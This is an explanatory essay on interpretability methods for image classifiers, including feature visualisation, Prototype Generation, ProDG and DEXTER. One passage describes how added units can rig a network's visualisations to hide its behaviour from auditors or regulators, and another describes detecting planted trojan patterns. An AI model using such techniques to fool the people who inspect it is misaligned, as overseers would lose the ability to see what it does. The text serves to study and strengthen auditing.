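| Source and preparation | Training photographs, average colour subtracted | The population behind the comparison, and what a pixel value of zero means |
| Size | 100 images | The typical error, here 0.08 for the sky |
| Class and subgroup shares | No birds, 50 sky, 50 forest | Why the sky gets about 0.8 instead of 0.4 or 1.2 |
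| Sampling rule | Random draw without duplicates | Whether the sample represents the source or a different population, as with k-means |
| Random seed | Seed 7, plus results for four other seeds | How to reproduce the sample, and how much the results vary |

Reporting the seed makes a result reproducible but doesn't prevent someone from choosing a seed that gives the result they want. With ten references from the half-sky collection, about 5.5 per cent of random samples contain two or fewer forest photographs and give the sky 0.32 or less. Someone who tried 20 seeds would have about a two-in-three chance of finding such a sample. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that compression could help prevent this, because its results vary less from run to run. Choosing the seeds in advance and reporting every result would also make this kind of selection harder.

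The checklist covers attribution maps but not concept-based explanations, which need further details. For Network Dissection, a report should state where the labels came from, which words were available as labels and what threshold a neuron had to pass. "Neuron 239 detects pool tables" would then become "among ADE20k's labels, neuron 239 overlaps most with pool tables, with a score of 0.069". For TCAV, a report should describe the concept images, the counterexamples and the class images.

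## Can a classifier be explained without reference images?

Reporting the details of a reference dataset lets readers judge an explanation, but the explanation still depends on those images. A method that used no reference images would avoid this dependence. The main candidate is feature visualisation, in which software synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or raises a chosen class score. The analyst then looks at the image to see what the network responds to.

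### How feature visualisation works

For a class $c$, the software searches for the image with the highest class score:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x f_c(x)$$

The software computes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this hundreds of times to create a new image. Integrated Gradients uses the same derivatives to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the score.

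With the additive bird score, 3 × wing + 2 × sky, the search raises both features to 1, so the finished image shows a wing and sky. This reveals that more sky raises the score, without using a forest photograph. An analyst whose reference photographs all showed sky would have given the sky zero attribution. For the other classifier, 3 × wing + 1.8, the derivative with respect to sky is zero, so the search would leave the sky unchanged. An analyst can therefore use feature visualisation to distinguish two classifiers that give identical scores on every sky photograph.

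With real networks, however, an unconstrained search usually ends in an image that gets a very high score but looks like noise. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images, such as a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They have to choose these constraints, which are assumptions about what photographs look like.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation as a stricter form of feature visualisation for class scores. It works as follows:

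1. The software starts with random noise, an image of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. It adjusts the noise until the classifier gives every class roughly the same probability, so the search starts without evidence for any class.
3. It shifts the image at random by up to half its width and height, rotates it by up to 180 degrees, rescales it to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its size, and runs the result through the classifier.
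4. It changes the pixels to raise the chosen class score while keeping neighbouring pixels similar. It then returns to step 3, for 512 rounds in total.

The random movements in step 3 discourage fragile patterns that raise the score only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

Tagade and Rumbelow compared activations layer by layer to check that the classifier processes these images like photographs. For each of 11 ImageNet classes, they averaged the activations from 100 photographs. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely other images' activations matched this average. The correlation is 1 when a layer's activations rank in the same order in both.

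| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

An older, widely used method did much worse in the examples shown. For a flute, the older method's image had a similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the prototype.

The prototypes matched the class average slightly better than real photographs did, but not in every layer. Tagade and Rumbelow had proposed that a prototype should be closer to the average than the photographs are throughout the network. This held in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers when measured by rank correlation, and in 55 when measured by the size of the differences in activation.

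An image can also be close to the class average without being natural. Every photograph has its own details, which move it away from the average, so an image with only the features the class shares could be closer to the average than any photograph while resembling none of them.

### Academic gowns and mortarboards

Tagade and Rumbelow then used prototypes to predict a classifier's mistakes. ResNet-18's prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the classifier would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed a much fainter face, so they predicted that the classifier would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible. They collected photographs from the internet to test both predictions.

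| Photographs | Accuracy | Average probability of "academic gown" |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned people in gowns | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Darker-skinned people in gowns | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both results were in the direction Tagade and Rumbelow had predicted, but the first is weak evidence. They report 50 photographs in each skin-tone group, which gives the gap of 12.5 percentage points a standard error of about 9.4 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to 31. A gap this large could easily arise by chance. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 72.5 per cent of 50 is 36.25 photographs. Groups of 40 would fit, with 29 and 24 correct, but the gap would then be even less certain.

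The mortarboard result is harder to judge because Tagade and Rumbelow don't give the number of photographs. If each set had 50, the 21.8-point gap would be almost three standard errors. But the percentages could also have come from sets as small as 13 and 44 photographs, which would make the gap much less convincing.

The two sets may also differ in other ways. A cap photographed alone probably fills more of the picture than a cap on someone's head, which would make it easier to recognise. That could explain the fall in accuracy, but not, by itself, why the probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Adding or covering a face in the same photograph of a cap would test the prediction more directly.

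The case study still shows a sensible way to use a prototype. The prototype suggested hypotheses that the analysts might not have thought of, and they tested these on real photographs. But two successful predictions can't show how often a prototype would suggest a false hypothesis.

### How independent of data is it?

Tagade and Rumbelow describe their method as data-independent, yet they used real images to choose its settings. They tried five ranges each for scaling, rotation and shifting, which gives 125 combinations. For each combination, they generated a goldfish prototype and compared its activations in ResNet-18 with the average activations for 100 goldfish photographs from the training set. They chose the combination whose prototype had the most similar activations.

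The goldfish photographs therefore affect every later prototype, though probably not by much. The best combination of settings had a similarity of 0.564 and the fifth best had 0.560, so different goldfish photographs might have changed which combination scored highest without noticeably changing the prototypes. Goldfish was not one of the 11 classes in the similarity test, and the same settings worked at least as well for InceptionV1, which was not used to choose them. Repeating the selection with photographs of flutes or dogs would show whether the choice of class matters.

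The software also uses the average and spread of the training images' colours to prepare its input. This is a smaller concern, because every photograph has to be prepared the same way for the classifier.

Once the settings are fixed, the software can generate a prototype without reference images, but analysts still need real images to check their interpretation of it. The prototype with the light-skinned face didn't show that the classifier was less accurate for darker-skinned people. Testing that required the collected photographs, and the result depended on their number and source. Tagade and Rumbelow also inspected ImageNet's training images to confirm that lighter-skinned people were over-represented.

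Tagade and Rumbelow presented the method as a workshop poster in 2023. They worked at Leap Laboratories, which sold an interpretability product, so they had a commercial interest in the result. This is another reason to test the method independently with more photographs.

### Can a visualisation mislead?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They added a few units to InceptionV1, including one that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The altered "feather" unit responds to feathers in photographs as before, but when the input is synthetic, it passes on the response of a different unit, such as one for doughnuts. Software that tries to visualise the feather unit therefore produces an image of a doughnut. The researchers could also make the software produce the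 Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a fixed pattern.

When Geirhos and colleagues altered the visualisations of the network's whole last layer, its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second technique used extra units that stay inactive for photographs and respond only to the extremely high activations that synthetic images produce. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy. A company could use such techniques to hide a classifier's behaviour from a regulator, so the researchers advise against relying on feature visualisation to audit someone else's network.

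Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. They applied their similarity test, the one Tagade and Rumbelow used, to standard visualisations of InceptionV1's classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a class was about as different from photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third.

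Their mathematical argument applies even to a perfect visualisation. An analyst who knows which images give the highest and lowest scores still knows little about the scores in between. Suppose the bird score is 3 × wing + 2 × sky, and a second classifier computes 2 × wing + 3 × sky. Both have a maximum of 5 when wing and sky are 1, and a minimum of 0 when they are 0, so their visualisations are identical. But for a forest photograph with a wing value of 0.8 and a sky value of 0.1, the first classifier gives 2.6, which is closer to the maximum, and the second gives 1.9, which is closer to the minimum. An analyst who had only the visualisations couldn't tell which classifier gave which score.

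Tagade and Rumbelow reply that their prototypes do much better on the similarity test. They also argue that the mathematical objection applies to every evaluation method, because two classifiers can agree on a whole test set and differ on some future image. They therefore recommend using prototypes alongside test sets.

The first reply answers the finding about ordinary networks, at least for the two networks tested. It doesn't establish that prototypes are reliable, because Geirhos and colleagues describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient. The second reply is only partly convincing. A test set can't cover every future image, but it can sample the kind of photograph a classifier will receive, whereas a prototype shows one extreme that the classifier may never receive. Tagade and Rumbelow concede that they don't address deliberate manipulation and can't prove that their method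 will give useful insights for every model.

A single extreme image can also leave out something important. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) tested methods for finding trojans, which are patterns planted in a network so that it assigns a chosen class to any image containing them. Human evaluators looked at each method's images and tried to pick the planted pattern from eight options. Prototype Generation was a featured entry, but according to the report, it may be difficult to use for this purpose at scale. If a network has learned many natural features for the chosen class, the analyst will probably have to generate more images and carefully tune how varied they are before the planted pattern reliably appears.

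### Do people learn more from synthetic images or photographs?

Top-activating photographs can miss what a unit responds to if the collection lacks the right images, but they are easier to understand than synthetic images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They gave participants a set of example images for a feature map in InceptionV1 and asked which of two photographs activated it strongly and which activated it very little.

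The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic examples, above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With photographs as examples, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72 per cent of the time with synthetic examples and 91 per cent with photographs. With only one example instead of a full set, accuracy fell to about 64 per cent for a synthetic image and 73 per cent for a photograph. Experts did no better than people with no experience of neural networks.

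The photographs may have had an advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair, since people mainly want explanations of how a network handles natural images. But the examples and the questions both came from ImageNet's validation set, so participants in effect had a perfectly matched reference dataset. If the questions had used X-rays or wildlife camera pictures, the ImageNet examples might have helped less. The synthetic images would have stayed the same, so a test with mismatched photographs would be the most relevant one for judging feature visualisation as an alternative to reference images.

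Borowski and colleagues also used only extreme photographs, which makes the task easier. They tested only one older visualisation method, so Prototype Generation might have done better or worse. Even so, their results show that avoiding reference images has a drawback, since people get less information from the older method's synthetic images than from well-matched photographs.

### Generating the examples instead of selecting them

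More recent methods use an image generator, a model that draws pictures from text descriptions, to try to get realistic examples without a reference dataset. These pictures can also show more than a heat map. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) points out that a heat map highlights the part of an image that matters but can't show whether the classifier responds to that part's colour, pattern or texture.

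Two methods by overlapping teams of researchers show what changes when a generator replaces a dataset. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, explain a prediction using the five training photographs that most activate each important unit in the network's last convolutional layer. First, however, they rearrange the units so that each one represents something more specific. The software looks at the position where a unit is most active and computes the unit's purity:

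$$\mathrm{purity}_k = \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ at that position, and the sum is over all units. If two units have activations of 3 and 4 and the rest are zero, the purity of the second is 4/5 = 0.8. The software searches for combinations of the original units that raise the purity, ideally until one combination has all the activation and the others have none. It adjusts the last layer's weights to keep the class scores the same.

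EPIC therefore uses reference images both as examples and to determine the combinations, which the software chooses to maximise purity on the training photographs it has selected. A different collection could produce different units as well as different pictures of them.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the photographs with pictures from a generator called FLUX. It first uses FLUX to generate a picture of each of the classifier's classes, with the class names as prompts, and assigns each unit the name whose picture has the highest purity for that unit. It then alternates between adjusting the combinations of units to raise the purity of the current pictures and adjusting the numerical version of the prompt so that FLUX generates purer ones. One penalty keeps the prompt close to the original class name, and another discourages nearly identical pictures.

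To explain a classifier's prediction for a photograph, the software finds the units that contribute most to the predicted class and generates pictures for each unit. It draws a box around the part of each picture that activates the unit, which helps the analyst ignore irrelevant surroundings.

The analyst doesn't have to supply photographs to *ProDG*, which Borycki and colleagues say synthesises its examples "directly from the frozen model's weights" and removes the need for external data. But the method still depends on FLUX, which learned to draw from an enormous number of pictures, and on a list of class names, which gives the search its starting points, much as Broden's labels gave Network Dissection its vocabulary. When the researchers removed the penalty that ties the prompts to the names, the pictures became less coherent.

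The evidence that people understand the pictures is mixed. In a user study, participants compared explanations that started from the most strongly activated class names with ones that started from random class names. On ImageNet, they chose the right explanation 73 per cent of the time, but each question covered only three photographs from that dataset. The result also doesn't show how much the search added, because one set of pictures started from the right class names.

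Participants ranked explanations by how well they reflected the classifier's decision, with lower ranks being better. *ProDG* had an average rank of 1.85, compared with 1.95 for the older InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. Borycki and colleagues report that *ProDG* differed significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. This must be a mistake, because the gap with EPIC is larger and their test uses the same threshold for both.

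Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits what they call generative prior bias. If FLUX can't draw a concept, the search may never find it, so they recommend a specialised generator for specialised subjects. This makes the method less appealing for hospitals, one of the settings they have in mind. A hospital that couldn't share its X-rays would need a generator trained on other X-rays, perhaps from a hospital with different equipment and patients.

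### From pictures to written reports

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) produces a written description of what a classifier relies on. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed sentence. The classifier scores the picture, and the software adjusts BERT's input so that it chooses words whose pictures score higher. A second model then captions each of 50 high-scoring pictures and summarises the captions in a report on the classifier's possible biases.

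*DEXTER* also describes its method as data-free, and there is some evidence that it can find real biases. The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. An ordinary classifier was right only 62.6 per cent of the time on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. The method found words that activate each class, and the researchers used those words to identify the unusual photographs in the dataset. Retraining with these groups raised accuracy on the worst one to 90.5 per cent. Fixing the classifier this way still required the photographs.

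In another test, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They gave one classifier equal numbers of men and women at each age and the other a skewed mixture. They compared *DEXTER*'s reports with reports that the same software wrote from the training photographs. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. Any two reports on faces and ages are likely to have a lot in common, so to interpret these figures we would also need to know how similar the reports on the two classifiers were to each other.

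### Is it the classifier or the generator?

Suppose a classifier's wolf score depends only on the animal, but the generator usually draws wolves in snow. The search will find a prompt that produces convincing wolves, but it won't remove the snow, because that wouldn't change the score. All 50 pictures may show snow, and the written report may list it as something the classifier relies on. The wildlife album caused the same mistake, but here the analyst can't look through the generator's training images to see how often wolves appear in snow.

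A generator makes pictures easier to recognise by filling in everything that usually accompanies an object, so the analyst can't tell from the picture which parts the classifier needed. Prototype Generation is less prone to this problem. If the background doesn't affect the class score, the method only pushes those pixels to be smooth, and nothing pushes it to draw snow there.

There is some evidence that image generators associate objects with their surroundings. FLUX and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. Researchers can also use such a model as a classifier, by checking which text description best helps it reconstruct a photograph. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that these classifiers relied substantially more on backgrounds than the baseline did. This evidence is indirect because recognising an object and drawing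 one are different tasks, though the same model does both.

The results for *DEXTER* show how hard it can be to separate the classifier's behaviour from Stable Diffusion's. When Carnemolla and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for 100 pictures of a puck, their classifier recognised none of them as a hockey puck. When they added ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations to the prompt, it recognised 79. These results don't show whether the classifier depends on the rink and the players to recognise a puck or Stable Diffusion draws pucks badly outside a hockey game.

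To test whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion affected their results, the researchers started the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the tiger class. They report that it consistently recovered features of the right class, which shows that the search can succeed from a bad starting point. The test doesn't show whether Stable Diffusion adds the same unnecessary background to every tiger, because improving the prompt wouldn't remove a background that doesn't affect the score.

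Using a second generator would be a stronger test. If one draws wolves in snow and the other draws them in forests, and the classifier scores both sets of pictures equally high, the snow is probably not essential. If both draw wolves in snow, the result is less informative, because the two generators could have learned this from similar photographs.

The analyst can test whether the snow contributes to the wolf score for a particular picture by changing only the background. If the score stays the same when grass replaces the snow, the snow did not contribute to it in that picture. If the score falls, the analyst should try several other backgrounds, since the classifier may be responding to the grass or to flaws in the edited picture.
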